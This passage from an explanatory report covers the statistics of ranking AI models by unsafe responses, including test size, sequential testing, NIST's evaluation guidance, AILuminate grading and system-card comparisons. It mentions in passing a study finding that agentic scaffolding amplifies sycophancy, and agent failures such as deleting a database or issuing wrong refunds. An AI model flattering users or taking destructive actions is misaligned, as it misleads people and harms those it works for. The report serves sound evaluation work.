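With the company's variance of 0.0396, a subset of 200 prompts can detect only gaps of about 3.9 points or more. The largest possible gap is 4 points, because only 4% of prompts are failed by one model and passed by the other. For 100 prompts, the formula gives a minimum detectable gap of 5.6 points, which is above that maximum. Even if A were the model that failed on all of the 4%, a test of 100 prompts would find the difference only about 21% of the time.

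Kotawala applied this check to 40 comparisons among five models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking by ability. In 11 of them, the test was too small to detect a gap of the observed size with 80% power. These included all seven comparisons with gaps of 2 points or less, and none with a gap above 5. A gap between 1.96 and 2.80 standard errors is statistically significant but fails this check.

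### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

Suppose the company runs 200 prompts anyway. If the true failure rates are 4% for A and 2% for B, an exact McNemar test reaches significance only about 17% of the time. Significance requires A to fail on at least six more prompts than B, a gap of 3 points, so an observed gap equal to the true 2 points can't be significant. Among significant results, the average gap is about 4.1 points, roughly twice the true one.

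An evaluator who then planned a second test to detect a 4-point gap would choose about 190 prompts and probably miss the difference.

Gelman and Carlin call this exaggeration a Type M (magnitude) error, and a significant result with the wrong sign a Type S (sign) error. At 80% power, significant results overstate the true difference by 12% on average, and about one in a million has the wrong sign. Exaggeration becomes a problem below about 50% power, and wrong signs below about 10%.

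In the 200-prompt test, only about one significant result in 3,000 is in the wrong direction. But if the true failure rates are 2.1% and 1.9%, and both models fail on the same 1% of prompts, about one in five is. Significant results are rare for that pair (0.6% of tests), and all of them show a gap of at least 3 percentage points, 15 times the true gap. A reader who sees only the significant results can't tell that the gap is exaggerated or reversed.

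Gelman and Carlin also warn against planning a test around the smallest difference that matters, because the true difference may be smaller. That is less of a problem for the company, because it doesn't want to pay for B if B prevents fewer than 200 unsafe responses a month. But the company can't treat a non-significant result as evidence that the models are equally safe.

### When neither model fails

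A test with no failures still limits how high the failure rate could be. If the true rate is p, the probability of no failures in n prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. After no failures in 100 prompts, the upper bound is 3%. An evaluator who wants to rule out rates above 0.1% needs 3,000 prompts without a failure.

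Two models with no failures in 100 prompts could therefore have very different failure rates. If A fails on 1% of such prompts and B on 0.1%, A has a 37% chance of passing all 100 and B has a 90% chance. If their failures are independent, both will pass in about a third of such tests, even though A fails ten times as often. The evaluator can conclude only that neither model's failure rate is likely to exceed the other's by more than about 3 percentage points.

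*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) uses a related rule to look for new types of failure in about 700,000 samples. It assumes that there are at most ten new types and that its search catches any type with at least ten examples. If the search finds no new types, the study rules out any that occur in more than 0.00286% of samples. A type at that rate would appear 20 times on average, with a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With ten such types, the chance of missing at least one is therefore at most 5%. The rule of three would give a bound of about 0.0004%, but only for a single type and a search that misses nothing.

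### Showing that a model is no worse

Often a developer will accept a new model that is no safer than the old one, as long as it isn't much worse. A non-inferiority test is the right method for this. The evaluator chooses a margin beforehand, such as 1 percentage point, and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the new model's failure rate minus the old one's. If the whole interval is below 1 point, the evaluator can conclude that the new model's failure rate is less than 1 point higher than the old one's.

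The required test size comes from the formula with δ replaced by the distance from the expected gap to the margin. If each model fails on 2% of prompts, including 1% of prompts on which both fail, a margin of 1 percentage point requires about 1,570 shared prompts, and a margin of half a point requires about 6,280.

This test can give a different answer from an ordinary significance test. With a 1-point margin, an interval from −0.5 to 1.5 points shows neither that the models differ nor that the new one is acceptable. An interval from 0.2 to 0.8 points shows that the new model is less safe but still within the margin.

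Choosing the margin means judging how much extra harm is acceptable. If the old model fails 2% of the time, a 1-point margin allows the new model to fail up to 3% of the time, which is 50% more failures. Small losses can also add up when each release is compared only with the one before. Six releases, each half a point worse than the last, could all pass with a 1-point margin and leave users with a model 3 points worse. Comparing every release with the same early model prevents this.

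An equivalence test uses a margin in both directions. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) used a margin of 2 points either way on 1,037 questions from a law school admissions test. It ran no equivalence test on the official 77-question exam, because 77 questions were too few for such a narrow margin.

The same reasoning applies to testing whether a difference is large enough to matter, which *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* recommends over testing whether it is zero. With 780 prompts, an observed gap of 1.5 points is significant, but it doesn't show that B would prevent 200 failures a month. If A's true failure rate were 5% and B's were 2%, and both failed on 1% of prompts, the company would need about 3,850 prompts to show that the gap is more than 2 points.

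### Testing in stages

Stopping early saves prompts when the gap is larger than expected. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first p-value below 0.05 raises the chance of a false positive. With five equally spaced checks, it rises from 5% to about 14%.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends methods from clinical trials that set a stricter threshold than usual for each look at the results. It uses Pocock's method, which keeps the threshold the same at every look. For two looks, the threshold is 2.18 standard errors instead of 1.96.

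To keep 80% power, the company would plan two stages of 431 prompts each. If the true gap is 2 points, it would stop after the first stage 46% of the time and use about 660 prompts on average, compared with 780 for a single test. If the models are equally safe, it would use about 850 on average.

The evaluator can also stop if a meaningful difference has become unlikely, or once the interval for the gap fits within an equivalence margin. When a test stops early for significance, the measured gap is exaggerated, for the same reason as in small tests. In the two-stage example, tests that stop at the first stage show an average gap of 2.8 points instead of 2.

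Arviv and colleagues tried their staged test on 1,000 pairs of models from a leaderboard for models that read images. When two models' scores differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the work. Differences below 1.2 points typically required the full benchmark of 14,400 examples. The staged test distinguished 76% of pairs, compared with 55% for a fixed sample of 1,200 examples, partly because it could continue well beyond 1,200.

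Other methods allow the evaluator to check the results after every prompt. In one, the evaluator starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 1.5 when only A fails and by 0.5 when only B fails. If the models are equally safe, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop and conclude that A is worse as soon as the score reaches 20. This would happen if only A failed on each of the first eight prompts where the models differed, since 1.5⁸ ≈ 25.6.

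These multipliers are examples of e-values, which *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026) defines as nonnegative quantities with an expected value of at most 1 when there is no difference. The multipliers 1.5 and 0.5 suit a pair in which three-quarters of discordant prompts go against A, and a test using them would need about 600 prompts on average for the company's pair. If only 60% go against A, the score shrinks in the long run and may never reach 20. An evaluator who can't guess the split can average over many possibilities, but this is less efficient. Kotawala's version needed 2.15 times as many questions as a single planned test on MMLU-Pro.

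Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that an ordinary 95% interval is valid only if the number of questions is chosen beforehand. A confidence sequence gives an interval after every question, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. Hsu and Shekhar also tested rules for choosing the next question and found that drawing it at random sometimes worked better.

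In *Knowing When to Stop*, the AISI researcher Pilditch (2026) instead stops testing when the interval for a model's score is narrow enough. In nine trials, this cut 57% to 97% of the planned responses and changed scores very little. The target width in those trials was 5 points, which is far too wide to separate failure rates of 4% and 2%, so comparing such models would require a narrower target. The software can also stop before the interval reaches the target if further responses are barely narrowing it. A narrow interval can still miss the true value. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time.

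Pilditch's software samples more cautiously when a measured rate is below 1%, in case rare events haven't appeared yet. An evaluator should therefore score unsafe responses as 1. If safe responses were scored as 1, the rates would be near 100% and the software wouldn't apply the extra caution.

### Many models or many categories

Ten models make 45 pairs, so the risk of a false claim is greater than with the six pairs in *PresenceBench*. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions. At least one of the six pairs differed significantly in 19% of simulations. (The figure would be 26% if the six tests were independent.)

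The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, which lowered the 19% to 4%. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5% divided by the number of tests, the next smallest with 5% divided by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. Mandujano Reyes also compared six real models on 1,497 questions. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly before correction, and three still did after either method.

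The correction raises the required size, so the plan has to include it. To detect the company's 2-point gap with 80% power, an evaluator would need about 1,200 prompts if the correction covers six pairs of models and 1,670 if it covers 45. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) compared 37 models, which make 666 pairs. With 100 simulated survey respondents, the correction raised the smallest detectable difference from 0.28 to 0.48 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of 0.28 after correction would take almost three times as many respondents.

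Comparing two models in ten categories of harm raises the same problem. If the models are equally safe in all ten, the chance of at least one false claim is about 40%. With a Bonferroni correction, finding a drop from 4% to 2% takes about 1,320 prompts in each category. A test of 1,000 prompts split evenly between ten categories can therefore detect only very large differences within each category.

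Correcting for multiple comparisons isn't always necessary. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) left its results uncorrected because it had one main test that pooled all models, and treated the comparisons for individual models as exploratory. That is reasonable if the evaluator names the main test in advance and doesn't later present an exploratory result as a finding. In a search for dangerous weaknesses, a strict correction may also cause the evaluator to miss a real one, while a false alarm may require only a second test.

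### Miller's recommendations and later work

Much of this work on language models builds on Miller's 2024 paper, which applied established methods of experimental design. Miller made five recommendations:

1. Calculate standard errors using the central limit theorem.
2. Use clustered standard errors for related questions.
3. Reduce variance by averaging several answers to each question, or by using the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers.
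4. Compare two models by their differences on each question.
5. Use power analysis to check whether a test, or a random subsample of it, can answer the question.

The third recommendation comes with a warning against lowering the temperature to get steadier answers. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature zero, the model always picks its more likely answer, so its chance on each question becomes either 0% or 100%. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and more attempts at each question can't reduce it.

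Miller's formula for test size is the one derived above, with separate terms for variation between questions and between attempts. In his example, detecting a 3-point gap takes 969 questions, and he suggests that new tests have at least 1,000. The example assumes a variance of 1/9 and is a poor guide for rare failures. With a variance of 0.0396, the smallest detectable gap with 1,000 prompts is 1.8 points, which is too large to distinguish models that fail on 0.4% and 0.2% of prompts.

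Later work mostly adds to these recommendations. It disagrees most clearly with the first, because normal-approximation intervals fail in small tests. Mandujano Reyes extends the paired and clustered methods to more than two models, and Arviv and colleagues replace the fixed test size with planned stages. Kotawala adds a check on published rankings. Kotawala also describes Miller's formula for test size as unpaired, but Miller derived it for paired comparisons.

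Software such as *evalci* (2026) now does much of the calculation, using the results for each question to compute intervals, significance tests and corrected comparisons of many models. Some safety research also considers test size from the start. *Safety Game* (2025), which compares ways of making a model's answers safer, stresses that SafetyBench's size matters for statistical significance and applies McNemar's test to the results.

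## What evaluation reports state and should state about a ranking

According to NIST, the US standards institute, many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured, let alone whether the measurement is valid. In early 2026 NIST published two documents meant to improve this. AI 800-3 covers the statistics of benchmark scores, and AI 800-2, a draft, covers how to run a benchmark and report the results.

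### An interval for each target

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3; Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) starts from the two targets described earlier, accuracy on the benchmark's own questions and generalized accuracy on all similar questions. The usual method, which divides the standard deviation of the scores by √n, gives the same interval for both.

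Take the earlier example of a model that fails half the time on 40 of 1,000 prompts and never on the rest. Its failure rate is 2%, and its 95% margins are:

| Method | Target: these 1,000 prompts | Target: prompts of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt per prompt, usual formula | ±0.87 points | ±0.87 points |
| Five attempts per prompt, separate formula for each target | ±0.28 points | ±0.67 points |

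The usual formula gives the right margin for prompts of this kind in general. For these 1,000 prompts alone, the margin is too wide because it includes the chance involved in choosing prompts, which are fixed here. The correct margin for one attempt per prompt would be 0.62 points, but an evaluator can't estimate it without running at least some prompts more than once.

NIST warns that two models may differ significantly when the target is performance on these prompts but not when it is performance on similar ones. Suppose a second model's results vary as much as the first's, its failures are on unrelated prompts, and five attempts per prompt show a gap of 0.5 points between the models. That gap is larger than its margin of 0.39 points for these prompts but smaller than its margin of 0.94 points for similar ones.

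Keller and colleagues also demonstrate generalized linear mixed models, which other fields use widely but AI evaluators rarely do. In its simplest form, such a model gives each AI system a number a and each prompt a difficulty u, and the probability p of a failure follows from

log(p/(1 − p)) = a + u.

The evaluator assumes that the difficulties follow a bell curve centred on zero and estimates its standard deviation from the results. If that standard deviation is 2, and a is −5 for model A and −6 for model B, the failure rates are:

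| Prompt | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical (u = 0) | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| One standard deviation harder (u = 2) | 4.7% | 1.8% |
| Two standard deviations harder (u = 4) | 26.9% | 11.9% |
| Average over all prompts | 3.2% | 1.4% |

The generalized failure rate, in the last row, is far above the rate on a typical prompt because about three-quarters of A's failures come from the hardest sixth of prompts.

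NIST tested 22 models on three benchmarks of ability. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, all the methods gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy. The mixed model's intervals were the narrowest, and the usual formula's were the widest. The narrower intervals come from extra assumptions, some of which an evaluator can check against the data.

The mixed model also estimates how hard each question is. On GPQA-Diamond, chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, but the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to the estimates. Evaluators who group safety prompts by a writer's guess at difficulty may therefore gain less than they expect.

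The results can also show where a score's uncertainty comes from. Some of the models averaged about 83% on each of two reasoning tasks, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. Their results varied more between questions on the table task and more between attempts at the same question on the fallacy task. The table score would therefore change more with new questions, and the fallacy score would change more with new attempts at the same questions.

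The assumption of a bell curve matters more for rare safety failures than for accuracy, because the average depends mostly on the hardest prompts, and a handful of failures gives little information about how difficulty is distributed among them. The simple version, like the single safety score in item response theory, also can't describe two models that are each safer on a different prompt group. An evaluator would have to add a separate term for each model on each prompt group.

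*What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) applies mixed-effects models to results that include SafetyBench and BBQ, a test of social bias. It names its main tests and corrects them with the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which limits the expected share of claimed differences that are false. It labels the analyses of single benchmarks as exploratory, so readers know how much weight to give them.

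### What NIST's draft asks of reports

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft's voluntary practices cover choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) describes how evaluators should report results. They should account for variation from both the randomness of a model's responses and the choice of test items. They should also consider publishing results for each item as well as totals, and qualify their claims. The draft warns that the statistics may leave out other sources of variation, such as prompt format, and describes publishing transcripts of the runs as an emerging practice.

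Item-level results would be the most useful thing to report for a ranking. With them, a reader can count the discordant prompts, calculate the paired difference, and reweight the prompt groups, none of which is possible with only two failure rates and their separate margins.

The Princeton researchers mainly object that the draft concentrates on average performance. They want reports to cover reliability too, which they divide into consistency between runs, robustness to changes such as rewording, the agent's ability to predict its own failures, and the severity of those failures. They base this on more than 500 benchmark runs with 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in which reliability improved much more slowly than accuracy.

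They ran each task five times and recommend repeated runs because an agent that always fails on the same tasks, like model B in the earlier example of repeated attempts, is easier to repair than one that fails unpredictably. But to find which model fails less on average, it is better to spend the budget on new tasks. An evaluator whose budget doesn't cover both could repeat a random subset of the tasks and run the rest once.

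The case for adopting their proposal on severity in every safety report is stronger. The draft mentions that high-stakes assessments may measure worst-case behaviour. The Princeton University researchers want reports to include the worst outcomes and the distribution of severity, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database as one failure each. They found some of these failures only by checking transcripts. In a customer-service test, the most common violations were wrong charges or refunds, which didn't show up in the final scores.

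NIST doesn't appear to have published a final version of AI 800-2. In July 2026, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a network of nine countries and the European Union, still linked to the initial draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced a new draft in November, but that draft is about how much advanced AI adds to what people can do.

The network's guidance also advises that evaluators should always score all models' outputs with the same criteria and graders, and should check an automatic grader against human judgements on a representative sample. NAAIMES calls it an open research question whether versions of a test that use fewer resources count as good practice. The document excludes refusal tests and the interpretation of results, so it gives little direct help with ranking models by unsafe responses.

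### Grades instead of ranks

MLCommons avoids a strict ranking in AILuminate by giving each system one of five grades. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, explain the method. They divide the system's share of violating responses by that of a reference system:

relative ratio = system's violation rate / reference's violation rate.

MLCommons sets the reference at the higher of the violation rates of the two best-scoring systems with relatively open weights and fewer than 15 billion parameters. Only the top grade has a fixed threshold, so as such systems improve, the same violation rate will earn a lower grade.

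If the reference's violation rate is 1%, the grades on the official test of 12,000 prompts work out as follows:

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | at most 0.1% of responses | 0 to 12 |
| Very Good | ratio of 0.5 or less | 13 to 60 |
| Good | ratio between 0.5 and 1.5 | 61 to 179 |
| Fair | ratio from 1.5 to just under 3 | 180 to 359 |
| Poor | ratio of 3 or more | 360 or more |

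Grades hide small differences within a band, which is useful when those differences are noise. But systems with 70 and 170 violating responses both get Good, while a system with 174 gets Good and one with 186 gets Fair. A system with a true violation rate of 1.45% should get Good, yet in about a third of tests it would reach 180 violations and drop to Fair, even if the reference's score never changed.

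Ghosh and colleagues consider mistakes by AILuminate's evaluator, a combination of several models, the largest source of error. They calculate an error band from the evaluator's rates of false-safe and false-unsafe labels. The band doesn't account for the choice of prompts or the randomness of responses. They acknowledge that it can span several grades, but the system still gets only the grade that matches its measured score.

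The evaluator rarely misses a violation but often flags safe responses. Ghosh and colleagues argue that this affects grades much less because the reference's score has the same bias. Sharing the bias does prevent every system from looking worse than the reference, but it also pulls the ratios towards 1. Suppose the evaluator catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses. If the reference's true violation rate is 1%, its measured rate is 2.9%. A system with a true rate of 3.5% has a measured rate of 5.3%, so its ratio to the reference falls from 3.5 to 1.8 and its grade rises from Poor to Fair. A system with no violations has a measured rate of 2%, which gives it a ratio of 0.68 and a grade of only Good.

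### Why a demo result isn't an official grade

MLCommons describes the 1,200-prompt demo test as a 10% random sample of the official test. Developers can use it freely but may not publish their results as official AILuminate results. The same applies to the practice tests, including an online version that uses the official evaluator. Only the official test, with its secret prompts and private evaluator, can lead to a published grade.

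Sample size is one good reason for this rule. On 1,200 prompts, a rating of Excellent allows at most one violating response. A system with a true violation rate of 0.3%, three times the 0.1% limit, would still meet that requirement 13% of the time. On 12,000 prompts, the rating would allow 12 violating responses, and the same system would almost never have so few.

The demo also uses an open model such as Llama Guard as its judge, so a demo score can differ from an official score for reasons unrelated to sampling. A developer who has seen the prompts can train a system on them, and a larger demo would not fix either problem.

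Reports should treat grades for individual hazard categories with the same caution, even on the official test. If the 12,000 prompts are split evenly among the 12 categories, each has 1,000 prompts, and one extra violating response can drop a system's grade in that category below Excellent.

### Comparisons in system cards

System cards, the safety reports that developers publish with new models, often compare two models' rates in a table. Readers can sometimes work out some of what the table doesn't show.

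In the comparison described at the start, Anthropic's card gives harmless-response rates of 96.94% (± 0.21) for Claude Fable 5 and 97.09% (± 0.20) for Claude Mythos 5. If these are 95% margins and the responses are independent, each rate comes from roughly 26,000 responses. The 0.15-point gap then has a standard error of 0.15 points, and a test for a difference gives p = 0.31. If the ± figures are standard errors instead, the evidence of a difference is even weaker (p = 0.60).

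The gap would be significant in a paired comparison if both models received the same requests and the correlation between their scores exceeded about 0.73. A correlation that high is slightly above the range Anthropic has reported for frontier models, but it is plausible for one underlying model with two sets of safeguards.

The margins could also be too narrow. The requests are in seven languages, and if each request appears in all seven, the responses to its different versions may be related. In the worst case, where a model always responds the same way to all seven versions, the true margin would be 2.6 times the one calculated as if the responses were independent. The table therefore supports the claim that both models respond harmlessly to about 97% of these requests, but not the ranking that its bold type and underlining suggest.

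Where a reader has only two rates, it is still possible to calculate how large the test must have been for the gap to be significant:

| Comparison | Rates | Independent cases needed per model |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, harmful responses | 3.06% and 2.91% | 99,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna, hidden instructions | 3.77% and 2.94% | 3,600 |
| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, hidden instructions, one attempt | 0.2% and 0.5% | 3,000 |
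| Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, hidden instructions, within 15 attempts | 2.0% and 5.5% | 225 |

These sample sizes do not account for pairing, which would usually lower them, and the published rates for the two Opus models are heavily rounded. At these sizes, the observed gap would just reach significance. A test planned to detect such a gap reliably would have to be about twice as large.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is the easiest of these claims to believe, since a few hundred attack goals would be enough to support it and the two models rank in the same order after one attempt and after 15. How well the results support the order of Sol and Luna depends on whether OpenAI's average covers thousands of separate cases or many variations on a few.

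A system card could give an interval for the gap itself in one extra column, as *ShellBench* does.

### A results table for two fictional models

Suppose an evaluator compares two fictional models, Heron and Plover. The report begins with how the test was set up:

| Item | Statement in the report |
|---|---|
| Target | Prompts of the kinds in the full set |
| Full set | 10,000 prompts: 9,000 plain requests and 1,000 jailbreaks |
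| Subset | 1,000 prompts: 700 plain requests and 300 jailbreaks |
| Selection | Random within each group, without replacement; same prompts for both models |
| Attempts | One per prompt, at each model's default settings |
| Labels | A model judge first; people then labelled all 2,000 responses, and the results use their labels |
| Judge's false alarms | 21 of Heron's 928 safe responses, 34 of Plover's 956 |
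| Failures the judge missed | 5 of Heron's 72, 3 of Plover's 44 |
| Main comparison | Failure rate with the full set's weights, 90% plain and 10% jailbreaks |

It then gives the results:

| | Heron | Plover | Only Heron fails | Only Plover fails | Heron minus Plover (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 12 of 700 (1.7%) | 8 of 700 (1.1%) | 8 | 4 | 0.6 points (−0.4 to 1.5) |
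| Jailbreaks | 60 of 300 (20%) | 36 of 300 (12%) | 36 | 12 | 8.0 points (3.6 to 12.4) |
| Full-set weights (90% and 10%) | 3.5% | 2.2% | | | 1.3 points (0.3 to 2.3) |
| Estimated usage weights (99% and 1%) | 1.9% | 1.3% | | | 0.6 points (−0.3 to 1.6) |

Without the weights, a reader would probably add up the failures, get failure rates of 7.2% and 4.4%, and conclude that the gap is 2.8 points. That is more than twice the estimate for the full set, because the subset contains three times the full set's share of jailbreaks.

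Because of the judge's errors, its labels alone would give Heron 88 failures and Plover 75, a gap of 13 instead of 28. The evaluator could have people read everything because the subset is small. With a larger test, the evaluator would have to use one of the corrections described earlier.

A full report would include the label for every prompt and list severe failures separately, however few there were. The interval for plain requests is rough because it depends on only 12 discordant prompts. An exact test on those counts gives p = 0.39.

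### A rule for declining to rank

The evaluator should decide before the test what result would justify a ranking. For Heron and Plover, the rule might use a margin of 1 percentage point, the smallest gap that would matter to the people choosing between them:

1. If the interval for the main comparison excludes zero, rank the models and give the interval. If the whole interval is also within 1 point of zero, add that the difference is too small to matter.
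2. If the interval includes zero and lies entirely within 1 point of it, report no meaningful difference.
3. If the interval includes zero and extends beyond 1 point, report that the test can't rank the models.
4. If a different reasonable set of weights changes the verdict, report both verdicts next to each other.

Under this rule, Plover ranks as safer on the full set's mix of prompts. With the usage weights, the interval runs from −0.3 to 1.6 points, so the test doesn't show which model is safer in ordinary use. The summary should include both results, because a reader who sees only the first might assume it holds for ordinary use.

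If reports didn't separate the second and third verdicts, a developer whose new model is less safe than the old one could run 50 prompts, find no significant difference, and announce that safety hasn't changed. Under the rule, that developer would have to report that the test was inconclusive.

One objection to a verdict of "can't rank" is that readers need a single order. To a company that has to buy one of two models, the verdict may seem unhelpful. Ghosh and colleagues designed AILuminate's overall grade for such readers, who have to decide whether to buy or release a system.

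A buyer who has to choose can still use an inconclusive result. When every failure counts the same, two models tested on the same random subset are always more likely to rank in the correct order than in the reverse order, so if the models are otherwise equal, it makes sense to pick the one that failed less. The interval is more informative than the order. For ordinary use, Plover could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 points worse than Heron to 1.6 points better. A buyer therefore risks little by choosing Plover if the two cost the same, but its benefit is unproven, which matters if it costs much more.

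When ranking many models, an evaluator can publish a range of places for each. Suppose three models fail on 2%, 3% and 4% of prompts, and the test can separate only the 2% model from the 4% model. The 2% model is then first or second, the 3% model could be anywhere from first to third, and the 4% model is second or third. Readers can still see the order by failure rate, and the ranges show which places could change on another set of prompts.
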